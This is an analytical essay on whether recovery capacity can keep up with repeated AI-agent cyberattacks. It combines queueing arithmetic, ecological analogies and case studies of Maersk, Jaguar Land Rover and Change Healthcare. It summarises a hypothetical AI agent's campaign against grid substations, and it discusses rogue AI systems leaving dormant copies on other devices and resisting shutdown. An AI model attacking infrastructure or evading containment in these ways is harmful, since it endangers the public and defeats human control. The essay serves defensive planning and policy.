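# Attack Tempo and Recovery Time: Testing Whether Resilience Is Enough Against AI Attackers

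## What the test asks and why it was proposed

The tempo test is a way to judge whether a society can live with repeated attacks by repairing the damage, or whether it must also stop the attacker. It compares recovery time with the time until the next damaging attack. Security researchers have begun to apply it to AI agents, programs built on AI models that carry out long tasks with little human supervision, because these agents may be able to attack computer systems more often and for longer than human teams can.

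Suppose that an attack on a power company wrecks some equipment and leaves one district without electricity. Skilled repair crews restore power in ten days. If the attacker never returns, the harm ends there. Now suppose that the attacker returns every week and does the same damage to a different district, while the crews repair one district at a time. After ten weeks, the attacker has struck ten districts and the crews have restored seven, so three are without power. After a year, sixteen are without power. The backlog grows because each attack creates ten days of repair work and a new attack comes every seven days, even though no attack is worse than the first and the crews never slow down.

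Repeated attacks alone do not defeat the company. If the crews needed three days per district, a weekly attack would still leave the whole region supplied four days out of seven, a harmful but stable situation.

The *function* in this example is the electricity that reaches households, not the equipment that delivers it. Function and equipment can recover at different times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on advanced AI, notes that New York's airports resumed operations fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights still ran late because road and rail delays kept airline employees from getting to work. *Minimum function* is the level of service below which people judge the harm unacceptable.

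An *attempt* is any attack, whether or not it does damage, and a *strike* is an attempt that reduces a function. The *strike interval* is the average time between strikes on the same function. *Recovery time* is the time from a strike until the function is restored. The *tempo ratio* is recovery time divided by the strike interval, which is about 1.4 for the crews who need ten days and about 0.4 for those who need three. When the ratio is above 1, the next strike comes, on average, before recovery is complete. *Compounding* is damage that makes later strikes more harmful or later recoveries slower, as when the first repairs use up the spare parts. In the example, the company falls behind even without compounding.

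Researchers who study floods and droughts already ask whether a community has time to recover before another event hits, according to *Unravelling compound risks of hydrological extremes in a changing climate* (2024), a review of that field. Unlike a flood or drought, an attacker can choose when to strike.

### Resilience and interdiction

Bengio and colleagues describe *resilience* as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to the shocks that AI brings. Resistance works before a shock, making it less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps critical services running during the shock, recovery restores normal service afterwards, and adaptation makes the system less vulnerable next time. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, their examples of resistance are multi-factor authentication and regular vulnerability checks. A company absorbs an attack by isolating infected parts of its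 network while backup systems run essential operations. It recovers by rebuilding from offline backups, and it adapts through incident reporting and incentives to invest in security.

Each of these affects a different part of the tempo test. Resistance makes attempted strikes fail and so lengthens the strike interval. Absorption leaves the interval unchanged but limits how far service falls. Recovery measures shorten recovery time, and adaptation can improve any of these if defenders complete it before the next strike. The glossary of the same report gives a shorter definition of resilience that omits "resist". The difference matters because, on the wider definition, anyone who claims that resilience is not enough has to show that stronger resistance would fail as well as faster recovery. Bengio and colleagues add that there is little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work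 in an AI context.

A second scheme sorts measures by the point at which they act. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace harm along a chain: developers build a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and wider impacts follow from that. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two links. What the paper calls adaptation acts on the rest, in three ways:

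- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. Against attacks on infrastructure, the paper suggests international agreements to track and prosecute cyberterrorists, and better detection of intruders.
- Defence accepts that the harmful use will occur and reduces the initial harm, for example by finding and patching software flaws with AI.
- Remedy accepts the initial harm and limits what follows from it. Hospitals can keep backup power, and cities can rehearse restarting the grid.

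In this scheme, resilience is the capacity to keep adapting by spotting risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. That cycle takes time too. Bernardi and colleagues warn that rapid AI development may raise problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage could become permanent if a harmful process runs unchecked even for a while. A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cites road safety as a precedent. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. This precedent is encouraging for adaptation in general but weaker for deliberate attacks, because attackers can study safety measures and look for ways around them.

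*Interdiction* means stopping the attacker or the attack before it does damage. The word comes from military usage. US Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, quoted in Aftergood's *Interdiction and Deep Operations* (2016), covers actions to "divert, disrupt, delay, or destroy" an enemy's capability before the enemy can use it effectively. Against an AI agent, interdiction could mean finding and switching off the hardware it runs on. The line between interdiction and resistance is not perfectly sharp, and some of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance counts as interdiction. As a rough rule, a defense is interdiction if it takes away some of the attacker's ability to attack, which a firewall does not do when it blocks one attempt and leaves the attacker free to make another.

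The effect of disrupting an attacker may not last. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response to a rogue AI system into containment, which halts the incident by cutting off computing, networks or power, and threat neutralization, which removes the danger before containment ends. He argues that lifting containment without neutralization restores the original danger, and that a contained system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. The time a disrupted attacker needs to resume strikes is its *reconstitution time*.

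### Velocity of attack and velocity of recovery

The fullest published statement of the test is in *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by security specialists from the companies Dreadnode and Cisco and the research institute RAND. They wanted to know when a cyberattack becomes as serious as a bombing, not whether to choose resilience or interdiction. They thought strategists lacked a measure for when an attack reaches that level. They observe that a destroyed substation counts as damage while a six-hour outage counts only as disruption, although the outage also has a real economic cost.

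Theorists of cyber conflict have long held that the effects of cyberattacks are reversible, because engineers can reboot systems, patch code and restore data from backups. Bahrami and colleagues think that AI undermines this view because it lets attacks happen at machine speed, while recovery stays slow because people do the work. Once attacks do damage faster than people can repair it, the unrepaired damage accumulates and leaves the target in what the paper calls "permanent degradation".

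The tempo ratio is the velocity of attack divided by the velocity of recovery. The paper does not fix the units, but the first could mean strikes per month and the second the number of recoveries defenders can complete per month, working on one at a time. The paper proposes to take the attack side from AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, and the recovery side from measures of infrastructure resilience. The attack side is less reliable. A benchmark can show that a model finds software flaws quickly, but that is closer to a rate of attempts than a rate of strikes, and failed attempts create no repair work for a power company beyond checking. Bahrami and colleagues also argue that benchmarks understate what AI systems can do with the right supporting software, so an estimate based on benchmarks could be too high or too low. They say the ratio still needs empirical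 calibration in each sector before planners can use it.

A backlog is "permanent" only while the strikes continue. In the power company example, the crews would clear sixteen dark districts in about five months if the attacker stopped. Each effect remains reversible, but continued strikes prevent the society from reversing them all. The paper describes two other routes to lasting damage that do not depend on a backlog. An agent could spend weeks inside a backup system, altering the data too subtly for anyone to notice, so that restoring the backup restores a corrupted state. Or an attack could destroy equipment that takes years to replace. Either could follow from a single strike, and a comparison of speeds would miss it unless recovery time included the whole period of rebuilding.

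The paper's main illustration, a hypothetical one, is the electric grid. It starts from a real experiment. In the Aurora test of 2007, Idaho National Laboratory showed that a cyberattack could physically destroy a 27-ton diesel generator by overriding its protective relays and forcing it to reconnect to the grid out of step. Bahrami and colleagues imagine an AI agent extending that logic across a region:

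1. The agent attacks several substations at once. It cycles relays out of phase at one, corrupts the software that balances load at another, and manipulates frequency regulation at a third.
2. Each fault looks different, so operators cannot easily tell whether the cause is mechanical, environmental or an intrusion.
3. Recovery from the compromise of one substation typically takes days of forensic analysis, manual inspection and controlled restart. Recovery from many changing faults at once has no known duration, because nobody has tested it at scale.
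4. The agent keeps producing new faults while engineers are still inspecting the old ones, and the grid cannot return to normal.
5. If the attack goes on to destroy extra-high-voltage transformers, replacements take between 18 months and three years.

The paper argues that, for residents, a grid held in this state for weeks is no different from one destroyed by bombs. The scenario shows how a backlog could form, but not that an agent could keep finding new ways into a grid after operators had cut network connections and switched to manual control. The whole result depends on the agent being able to do this. Bahrami and colleagues acknowledge that the open literature contains no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic cyber campaign.

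The backlog would last only as long as the attacks, but the authors conclude that governments should mandate "resilience by design" rather than try to stop the attacker. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are already widespread, and users can retrain them without oversight and run them on their own machines with no audit trail. The authors therefore think that regulation cannot control offensive AI directly and that policy should harden the targets. They propose automated security standards for open-source software, federal purchasing rules that reward compliance, and payment for the volunteers and small teams who check AI-written patches. They doubt that markets would do this unprompted, and point out that in 2022 the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its syndicates to exclude losses from state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

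This reasoning has a gap, because a government that cannot prevent people from downloading a model may still be able to find and shut down the computers running a particular campaign. The remedy also addresses only part of the problem. Better-patched software would make more strikes fail, but it would not help engineers inspect a substation or obtain a transformer any faster.

### The argument in five premises

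The case for saying that resilience is not enough, and that interdiction is necessary, rests on five premises about some particular function:

1. Strikes on the function can recur.
2. Recovery from each strike takes time.
3. People need some minimum level of the function.
4. Strikes can arrive faster than recovery can keep up.
5. No remaining measure except interdiction lowers the strike rate.

If all five hold, damage accumulates until the function falls below its minimum, unless somebody stops the attacker. The word "remaining" is important because defenders may still be able to repair faster or limit the damage from each strike, even when only interdiction can reduce the number of strikes. The conclusion therefore follows only where defenders have already taken those steps and found them insufficient.

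Past cases show that strikes can recur. Bahrami and colleagues list two cyber operations against Iranian petrol stations, which they attribute to Israel. The first disabled about 80 percent of more than 4,300 stations in October 2021, and the second disabled about 70 percent in December 2023. Iran had two years between them to harden the system. But recurrence alone proves little. The second operation could disable that many stations only because most were working again, which puts the tempo ratio below 1.

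Few people would deny that recovery takes time, but they disagree about how long it takes and whether AI lengthens it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts disagree about how much advanced AI would raise recovery costs for smaller firms. Some expect more thorough attacks to do more damage. Others reply that an intruder with administrator access can already reach most of what matters in such a firm, and that the cost of restoring it depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill. If they are right, AI would raise the tempo ratio mainly by making attacks more frequent. The premise that recovery takes time also assumes that recovery is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes recovering by a given date from avoiding a permanent endpoint such as extinction, and comparing the speeds of attack and recovery doesn't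 apply to permanent harm.

Where to set the minimum is partly a value judgment. Engineers can measure how long a hospital can run on its generators, but it is a political question how many days a society should tolerate without power or insurance payments. The answer can change the test's result even when the measurements stay the same.

Whether strikes can outpace recovery is an empirical question, and it is seriously disputed. Bahrami and colleagues concede that AI may also find and patch flaws at machine speed. They claim only that attackers have the advantage for now, because they choose the time and target and face none of the procurement and compliance rules that slow defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides: attackers choose when to strike and need only one success, but attacks take time, and cyber conflict moves at network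 speed at the tactical level but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. The tempo ratio depends on that slower pace, because it counts completed strikes on one function over weeks or months.

The premise about interdiction faces two objections. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) starts from the same machine-speed attacks but recommends more resilience, because complete protection is infeasible and systems should keep their critical functions going while they recover. An advocate of that approach can say that defenders have not yet run out of other measures. The second objection is that interdiction may not lower the strike rate either. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system confined to datacentres is relatively straightforward, but tracking down a rogue system could be "very difficult or effectively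 impossible", and it is unclear whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. If interdiction would not lower the strike rate, a tempo ratio above 1 would show that resilience was failing, but not that anything else would work.

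## How strike frequency and recovery time combine

How much function people lose depends on the tempo ratio, how much each strike takes away, how many repairs can go on at once, and whether the attacker can choose when to strike. The examples in this part of the argument use an invented town and repair crews, and their figures are calculated from stated assumptions. They hold the repair time for each strike constant, although damage often slows later repairs.

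### The recovery curve

Engineers plot the level of a function against time to see what a strike costs. The line drops when the strike lands and climbs back as crews repair the damage. The area between this *recovery curve* and full service is the total loss. Bruneau and colleagues, who worked on earthquakes, proposed that area as a measure of resilience. Li, Punzo and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks*, write it as an integral:

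loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

Here Q(t) is the quality of the infrastructure at time t, as a percentage, t₀ is when the disruption occurs and t₁ is when the infrastructure has fully recovered. In a study of how heat would affect Britain's railways, Li and colleagues redefined Q as the share of travel demand that the railway could meet, so that it measured function instead of the condition of equipment.

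Suppose a strike cuts a town's electricity supply by 10 percent and crews restore it all at once after four weeks. The loss is 10 × 4 = 40 percent-weeks, about as much electricity as the town would lose in 2.8 days of total blackout. If the crews instead restore the supply steadily over the four weeks, the shortfall plotted over time forms a triangle, and the loss is 20 percent-weeks. Recovery takes four weeks in both cases, but the town loses half as much electricity in the second.

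The area also doesn't show how deep the loss goes. A hospital might cope for four weeks with 10 percent less power but fail during 2.8 days with none. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) therefore also measures the maximum drop in performance and the deficit that remains afterwards. According to *Resilience* (2026), slowing a breakdown can keep a system from reaching its lowest level, so that recovery starts from a better position and may go faster.

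Damage and repair can also overlap within a single attack. In *Mathematical Modeling of Cyber Resilience*, Kott, Weisman and Vandekerckhove (2023) modelled a vehicle whose automated defenses work to restore its performance while malware degrades it, so the performance curve shows the net effect of both.

With repeated strikes, the areas add up. If the town suffers one strike a week and each strike costs 40 percent-weeks, then every week adds another 40 percent-weeks of loss, and over a long period the town lacks 40 percent of its supply on average. In general, the mean loss is the lost area per strike divided by the strike interval. When the whole loss from a strike lasts until the repair is complete, this becomes:

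mean loss = loss per strike × tempo ratio

For the town, that is 10 percent × 4, or 40 percent. The formula assumes that losses from different strikes add up, which stops being true when strikes hit the same equipment twice or the total approaches 100 percent.

### The same comparison in ecology

Ecologists who study fires and storms compared the two times long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Landscape Disturbance*, a textbook chapter by Turner, Tinker and colleagues (2002), describes a landscape with two numbers. *T* is the interval between disturbances divided by the time a disturbed site needs to recover, so it is the inverse of the tempo ratio. *S* is the size of a disturbance divided by the size of the landscape.

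The two numbers come from a computer simulation that ecologists published in 1993. It placed disturbances of a fixed size at random on a grid, at fixed intervals, and let each disturbed site grow back on a set schedule. The simulation produced three kinds of behavior:

- When disturbances were rare compared with recovery and each hit a small part of the landscape, the landscape stayed stable and varied little. The hardwood forests of the northeastern United States behave like this.
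- When the interval was close to the recovery time and each disturbance hit a large part, the landscape was still stable but swung widely between states, as the high forests of Yellowstone do.
- When the interval was much shorter than the recovery time and each disturbance hit a large part, the landscape could become unstable and turn into something else. The ecologists' example was dry country where the pattern of fires has changed.

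The unstable case required both frequent disturbance and a large *S*. At a tempo ratio of 4, a region that loses 1 percent of its supply per strike has a mean loss of 4 percent, while one that loses 10 percent per strike has a mean loss of 40 percent. Turner and colleagues point out that people can raise *S* either by making disturbances larger or by shrinking the landscape. A society does something similar when it moves a service from a hundred sites to five, because each successful strike then removes a larger share of the service.

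Calculations based on repair time don't cover the change into "something else". *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes engineering resilience, the speed of recovery, from ecological resilience, the size of the shock a system can take without settling into a different state. Its example of engineering resilience is the Italian blackout of 2003, which led to the cancellation of 110 trains and every flight in the country. Power returned to most places within hours, and daily life went back to normal. The tempo ratio describes systems like this, which can return to their old state and differ only in how long that takes. It doesn't apply to a burned scrubland that regrows as grass, because the scrubland hasn't returned and so has no recovery time.

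### When every repair can start at once

The simplest assumption about repair is that the utility has an unlimited number of crews, so repair of any failure can begin as soon as it occurs. Wei, Ji and colleagues (2012) made this assumption in *Non-Stationary Random Process for Large-Scale Failure and Recovery of Power Distributions* when they modelled the power cuts from Hurricane Ike, which struck Texas and Louisiana in 2008.

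In the town, each strike removes 10 percent of the supply for four weeks, so the strikes still unrepaired today are those from the past four weeks. If strikes come once a week on average, the average number unrepaired is four and the mean loss is 40 percent. But strikes that arrive at random are unevenly spread, so some four-week periods contain one and others contain seven. If the strikes are independent, the number in a four-week period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of random events, with a mean equal to the tempo ratio.

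The town falls below half its supply when at least six strikes are unrepaired. With a mean of four, that happens about 21 percent of the time, or eleven weeks a year. If strikes come only once a fortnight, the mean loss halves to 20 percent, but the time below half supply falls by a factor of thirteen, to about 1.7 percent, or six days a year. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of minimum function.

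| Random strikes, on average | Tempo ratio | Mean loss | Time below 80% of supply | Time below 60% | Time below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 4 | 40% | 76% | 37% | 21% |
| Every two weeks | 2 | 20% | 32% | 5% | 1.7% |
| Every four weeks | 1 | 10% | 8% | 0.4% | 0.06% |

When repair capacity is plentiful, loss grows smoothly as the tempo ratio rises, with no threshold at 1. The backlog doesn't grow without limit, because more frequent strikes only mean more repairs under way at the same time. The minimum function the town requires sets the limit on the ratio. If the town must have at least half its supply 99 percent of the time, it can tolerate a ratio of up to about 1.8, or randomly timed strikes averaging one every sixteen days. If each strike removed 2 percent instead of 10, the town could meet the same standard at a ratio of about 15, with a strike nearly every other day.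 A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't show that resilience has failed when repair capacity is plentiful, and reading it that way leads to calling for interdiction too early.

These figures assume that every strike cuts power to another 10 percent of the town. An attacker who can see which areas still have power would try to ensure this. If the town has ten equal districts and weekly strikes hit them at random, some strikes land on districts that are already dark and only prolong the outage there. The mean loss then falls from 40 to about 33 percent, and the share of time spent below half power falls from 21 to about 7 percent.

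### When repair crews are limited

Real repair capacity is finite, so there is a true threshold at which strikes create repair jobs faster than crews can clear them. Suppose there are two strikes a week, each strike creates six jobs, and the crews can clear ten jobs a week. The backlog then grows by two jobs a week and reaches 104 after a year, when a new job has to wait more than ten weeks before anyone starts on it. No minimum level of function is safe while the strikes continue, because the backlog keeps growing without limit.

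*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) derives this condition for software security. AI tools find flaws, which join a queue that staff clear at a limited rate. The queue stays stable only if the long-run average arrival rate is below the average repair capacity. The same arithmetic applies to strikes and recovery, but Faghani's results do not measure recovery from strikes, because the queue holds known flaws, most of which no attacker has yet used.

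Faghani also distinguishes a surge from a lasting excess. When a new AI tool first examines old software, it may find years' worth of flaws at once, then fewer as they run out. New code, however, keeps adding flaws. The same distinction applies to attacks. If 12 jobs a week arrive for only a month, the crews end it 8 jobs behind, and if arrivals then fall to 6 a week, they catch up in two weeks. An attacker with a fixed stock of ways in, who cannot find more once defenders close them, may exceed repair capacity for a time without causing a permanent backlog.

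If each crew handles one strike at a time, the backlog grows once the tempo ratio exceeds the number of crews. The threshold is therefore 1 only for a defender who can carry out one recovery at a time, and a defender with unlimited crews has no threshold. The power company in the opening example had a ratio of 1.4, so it would have kept up if its crews could have repaired two districts at once.

In the town, where one crew takes four weeks to make a repair and strikes come weekly, the ratio is 4, and five crews are enough. With three crews and exactly one strike a week, the town drops below half its supply at the twelfth strike and loses the last of it at the twenty-eighth. The early weeks would give little warning, because at least half the supply stays on through the first ten weeks, much as it would with ample crews.

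Long outages also occur below the threshold. If jobs arrive one by one at random and repair times vary randomly around their average, crews who can clear ten jobs a week will have about nine unfinished jobs on average when nine arrive per week, and about 99 when 9.9 arrive. The average time from a job's arrival to its completion rises from one week to ten. A defender who plans for repair capacity only slightly above the expected strike rate will therefore suffer long outages.

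This makes recovery time harder to measure, because the time from strike to restoration includes waiting, which depends on how many other strikes have landed. Records from quiet periods leave out most of the waiting that an attack campaign would cause, while records from overloaded periods would make the defender look slower at each repair than they are. An analyst needs the working time per repair and the number of repairs that can run at once to find the threshold, and the full time until service returns to find how much people suffer.

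Adding repair capacity and reducing the damage per strike also have different effects. Faghani simulated 260 connected computer systems with flaw discovery running at eight times its normal rate. Doubling repair capacity left an average of 0.33 unfixed flaws per system, while weakening the links through which a compromise could spread left an average of 0.88. Isolation can limit how far an intruder gets, but it doesn't shorten the queue of repairs.

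### Why the two speeds need common units

The velocity ratio that Bahrami and colleagues propose is meaningful only if both velocities count the same thing over the same period. If attackers strike twice a week and each strike creates six jobs, defenders who clear ten jobs a week are falling behind, because the ratio is 12 divided by 10, or 1.2. Dividing the 2 strikes by the 10 jobs would give 0.2 and wrongly suggest that the defenders have ample capacity.

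The recovery time and the strike interval must also cover the same area. Suppose a country of a hundred similar towns suffers one strike a week, each on a random town, and a town needs four weeks to recover. Dividing one town's recovery time by the country's strike interval gives a ratio of 4. But a given town is hit only once every hundred weeks on average, so its own ratio is 0.04. The national ratio is still useful if all the towns depend on the same repair crews, because the country then needs more than four crews to keep up.

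One safeguard is to multiply a rate by a time, such as strikes per week by weeks per recovery, so that the units cancel. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) does this for an earlier stage of an attack. It divides the rate at which defenders detect an intruder by the rate at which the intruder gets past each defense, and a ratio below 1 means the defenders are at a disadvantage. In its model, a small change in this ratio changes the chance of a breach as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. The strike rate can therefore rise sharply even if the number of attempts stays the same.

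Even a correctly built ratio doesn't show how fast attacks and recovery are in absolute terms. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the unpatched flaws in a piece of software as a queue, which flaws leave when a defender patches them or an attacker exploits them. In this model, if AI quadruples the rates at which flaws arrive, defenders patch and attackers strike, the number of open flaws at a typical moment stays the same, but attackers exploit four times as many per month.

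If strikes came four times a week and each repair took one week instead of four, the town's tempo ratio would still be 4 and its mean loss still 40 percent, but it would suffer about 208 strikes a year instead of 52. The two situations are equally bad when the harm comes mostly from lost hours of service, but the faster one is much worse when each interruption does its own harm, as when a factory must scrap a batch or a hospital must move patients. Defenders who speed up repairs as much as an attacker speeds up strikes can therefore hold the ratio steady and still see the total harm rise.

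### When the attacker chooses the moment

So far the strikes have arrived at random or on a fixed schedule, regardless of how repairs are going. An attacker who watches the repairs can do more damage with the same number of strikes. The effect is clearest for a single component that a function cannot work without, such as the only transformer that feeds a town.

Let the tempo ratio be 1, so that the component takes four weeks to repair and strikes come every four weeks on average. If the strikes are random, the component works at a given moment only when no strike has landed in the previous four weeks. The expected number of strikes in that period is one, and the Poisson formula gives a probability of e⁻¹, or 37 percent, that there were none. The component is down for the remaining 63 percent of the time. (This assumes that a strike on a broken component restarts the four weeks. If it has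 no effect, the figure is 50 percent.)

If the attacker instead strikes each time a repair ends, the strikes come exactly every four weeks, no more often than before. But the component is down the whole time, because each strike hits as soon as it is repaired and none lands while it is still broken.

| Tempo ratio | Time down, random strikes | Time down, strikes timed to the end of each repair |
|---|---|---|
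| 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 100%, with half the strikes to spare |

Timing makes little difference when strikes are rare, because few of them would overlap. It also makes less difference at high ratios, where random strikes already keep the component down most of the time. The advantage of timing is greatest at a ratio of 1. If the component is essential and the attacker can time strikes this well, the attacker can deny the function permanently at any ratio of 1 or more, so 1 is a threshold in this case.

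To do this, the attacker must learn when the repair ends and have an attack ready that still works on the repaired component. Many repairs change the equipment, if only by closing the attacker's way in. An attacker who needs two weeks to find another way in leaves the component running for two weeks in every six, so it is down 67 percent of the time, barely more than under random strikes. An AI agent that shortened that search to a day would raise downtime to about 97 percent.

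An attacker can choose when to strike as well as what to strike. Most network studies that compare random with deliberate damage, including those that Li and colleagues review, vary only the target, removing parts of the network either at random or in order of importance. A network that survives the loss of its most important station may still fail if an attacker hits a less important one each time it reopens.

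### What averages hide

An attacker can also save up strikes and release them together. Consider three schedules for the town with ample repair crews. All have an average of one strike a week, a tempo ratio of 4 and a mean loss of 40 percent:

- With a strike exactly every week, four strikes are always unrepaired. Supply stays at 60 percent and never falls below half.
- With random strikes, supply is below half 21 percent of the time.
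- With six simultaneous strikes every six weeks, supply falls to 40 percent for four weeks and then returns to normal for two. It is below half 67 percent of the time, and no other schedule with the same number of strikes could do worse.

If the town's minimum function is half its supply, the first schedule is tolerable and the third is not, even though both have the same tempo ratio and mean loss. Clustering also weakens the benefit of having fewer strikes. Halving the number of strikes reduced the time spent below half supply from 21 to 1.7 percent when the strikes were random, but only from 67 to 33 percent when the attacker saved up six at a time. But to save up strikes, the attacker must keep six prepared attacks ready for weeks without defenders discovering or accidentally disabling any of them.

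Failures can cluster even when nobody plans them. During Hurricane Ike, the utility that Wei and colleagues studied recorded fewer than five new failures an hour until the evening of September 12. The rate then jumped to 25 an hour and peaked at nearly 50 around landfall. The average over the two days was roughly ten an hour, which would have been a poor guide to the number of crews needed on the worst night. Failures also lasted longer once the storm had arrived.

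Attackers can also attract other attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this process at each flaw while defenders work on a patch. If attacks behave like this, one strike makes another more likely soon afterwards, and the Poisson figures for the town are too optimistic because they are based on independent strikes.

The severity of strikes varies too. *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes 100 simulated attacks on one computer network with an automated defender. The average curve falls moderately and then partly recovers, but in 16 percent of the attacks the fall was twice as deep as the average.

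Recovery times also have extremes. Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source software projects between 2016 and 2024 and found that both discoveries and repairs came irregularly, with very long delays much more common than a simple random model would predict. If crews are unlimited and strikes are random, such delays don't change the share of time the town spends below half its supply, as long as the average recovery time stays the same. But Yun and colleagues prove that when repair times include enough very long delays, a high backlog tends to persist, even if new flaws arrive completely at random. For the town, the eleven weeks a year below half supply would therefore come less often as scattered bad days and more often as long stretches, which are harder to cover with fuel reserves and backup generators.

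## How long recovery takes for infrastructure, institutions and trust

One incident can have several recovery times, depending on which function an analyst follows and what counts as restored. After a cyberattack in June 2017, the shipping company Maersk had all its port terminals working again within five days (Gronholt-Pedersen, *Maersk Says All Major IT Systems Back Online After Cyber Attack*, 2017). But its business volumes suffered for "a couple of weeks in July", according to Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017), which puts their recovery at about seventeen days. If an attacker had struck every ten days, the tempo ratio would have been 0.5 for the terminals and 1.7 for the volumes.

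### Measuring recovery time

Recovery time depends on which function is measured, so that choice comes first. People may get a service back long before anyone replaces the equipment. Hurricane Irene washed away fifteen bridges in Vermont in 2011. Rebuilding them all took years, but the storm isolated communities for only days or weeks, and they coped well, according to a speaker quoted in the National Academies' *Recoverability as a First-Class Security Objective* (2018), the record of a workshop on recovery from cyberattacks.

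Defining a system's minimum function requires both a level and a time limit for restoring it. A Citigroup executive told the workshop that banks must settle their accounts at the end of every business day, and that regulators may take over a bank that can't operate for several days in a row. Richard Danzig of Johns Hopkins University thought a month's shutdown might be acceptable for some systems but catastrophic for an election or a stock market. A former engineer at a large web company expected its systems to recover within minutes.

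Recovery time is measured from when a system's function declines. This may be some time after the intruder gets in and long before anyone notices, since in some sectors more than 100 days pass between attack and detection. If an attacker corrupts a land registry, the registry stops being reliable that day, even if clerks discover the corruption months later.

There are at least four places to stop the clock:

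- when the first users get some service back;
- when all users have full service again;
- when staff have cleared the work that piled up during the outage;
- when engineers have replaced the damaged equipment.

The choice depends on which harm the minimum is meant to prevent. A patient who needs medicine is safe once the pharmacy can dispense it, but a pharmacy that has run out of cash also needs its unpaid claims settled. Any of these dates may also be premature. Danzig observed that people can see when a hurricane has ended, but after a cyberattack the intruder may only have moved to another part of the system.

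Reports on recovery time should cover slow recoveries as well as the median. Suppose an attacker hits ten similar sites, one every two weeks, and nine recover in a week while the tenth takes a year. The median recovery time is one week and the mean is about six, giving tempo ratios of 0.5 and 3. The mean determines how much repair work is under way at once, so a planner who used the median would provide too few crews. A useful report would therefore give the mean, the median, the time by which 90 percent of users had recovered and the number still waiting. Leaving out unfinished recoveries makes the average look too short, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

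Published cases are a poor sample for estimating these figures. Journalists and legislators focus on severe incidents, and most of the dates come from the affected organisations, which have reasons to announce recovery early. The cases below are more useful for showing what slows recovery than for estimating a sector's average recovery time.

### Restarting and catching up

The NotPetya malware hit Maersk on June 27, 2017, according to Port Technology's *Maersk Claims Victory Over Cyber Attack* (2017). Three days later, almost all the ports run by its subsidiary APM Terminals were open, although some worked slowly and one Rotterdam terminal was still in serious difficulty, according to the subsidiary's customer notice, *Cyber-attack update* (2017). Maersk reopened its key applications on July 3 and expected all 1,500 of its applications to work within another week.

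The company's chairman later gave a larger count, saying that staff had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) reported that repairing the terminal systems took two weeks. The two durations could both be correct, because a system can be installed before it works normally.

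In the meantime, Maersk employees used WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes to move cargo, and volume fell by only 20 percent, the chairman said in remarks reported by CIO Dive. If the fall lasted the whole ten days, Maersk lost the equivalent of two days of normal business. But manual work leaves a backlog. HLPFI's *Maersk makes progress on recovery* reported that Maersk's booking portal was already handling normal traffic while the company's freight-forwarding arm was still working through large numbers of electronic bookings from the previous days.

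The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover had no comparable way to keep producing. It shut down its computer systems after an attack at the end of August 2025, and its factories stopped. The company began a phased restart on October 8, more than five weeks later, and said production returned to normal by mid-November. Deliveries took longer to recover because new cars had to travel to dealers around the world. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK economy at £1.9 billion, spread across about 5,000 organisations.

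Jaguar Land Rover took roughly four times as long as Maersk to restart, but it lost more than five weeks of output, while Maersk lost the equivalent of about two days. Most of that difference arose because Maersk's staff could do more of their work without computers, which a planner comparing only recovery times would miss.

### Several services, several recovery times

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between American insurers, hospitals, doctors and pharmacies. Criminals entered its network on February 12, 2024, and encrypted its systems nine days later. The company cut the connections to its data centers to keep the malware from spreading, and this also stopped services the attackers had not reached. Recovery time should include that interruption, because customers lost those services too.

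The dates in the table come from the UnitedHealth chief executive's testimony to a Senate committee (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024), UnitedHealth Group's *Information on the Change Healthcare Cyber Response*, and two news reports, Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare restores claims clearinghouse* and KFF Health News' *Change Healthcare's Claims Center Is Back Online Months After Cyberattack* (2024).

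| Time after encryption | State of recovery |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 99% of pharmacies could process claims |
| About 5 weeks | Main tools for submitting medical claims restored |
| 6 weeks | Checks on patients' insurance eligibility restored |
| 9 weeks | Service that checks claims and routes them to insurers restored |
| 10 weeks | Payments at about 86% of their earlier level |
| 9 months | Clearinghouse, the central exchange for claims, restored; work on some other platforms continued |
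| 13 months | Providers had repaid $5.5 billion of emergency loans |

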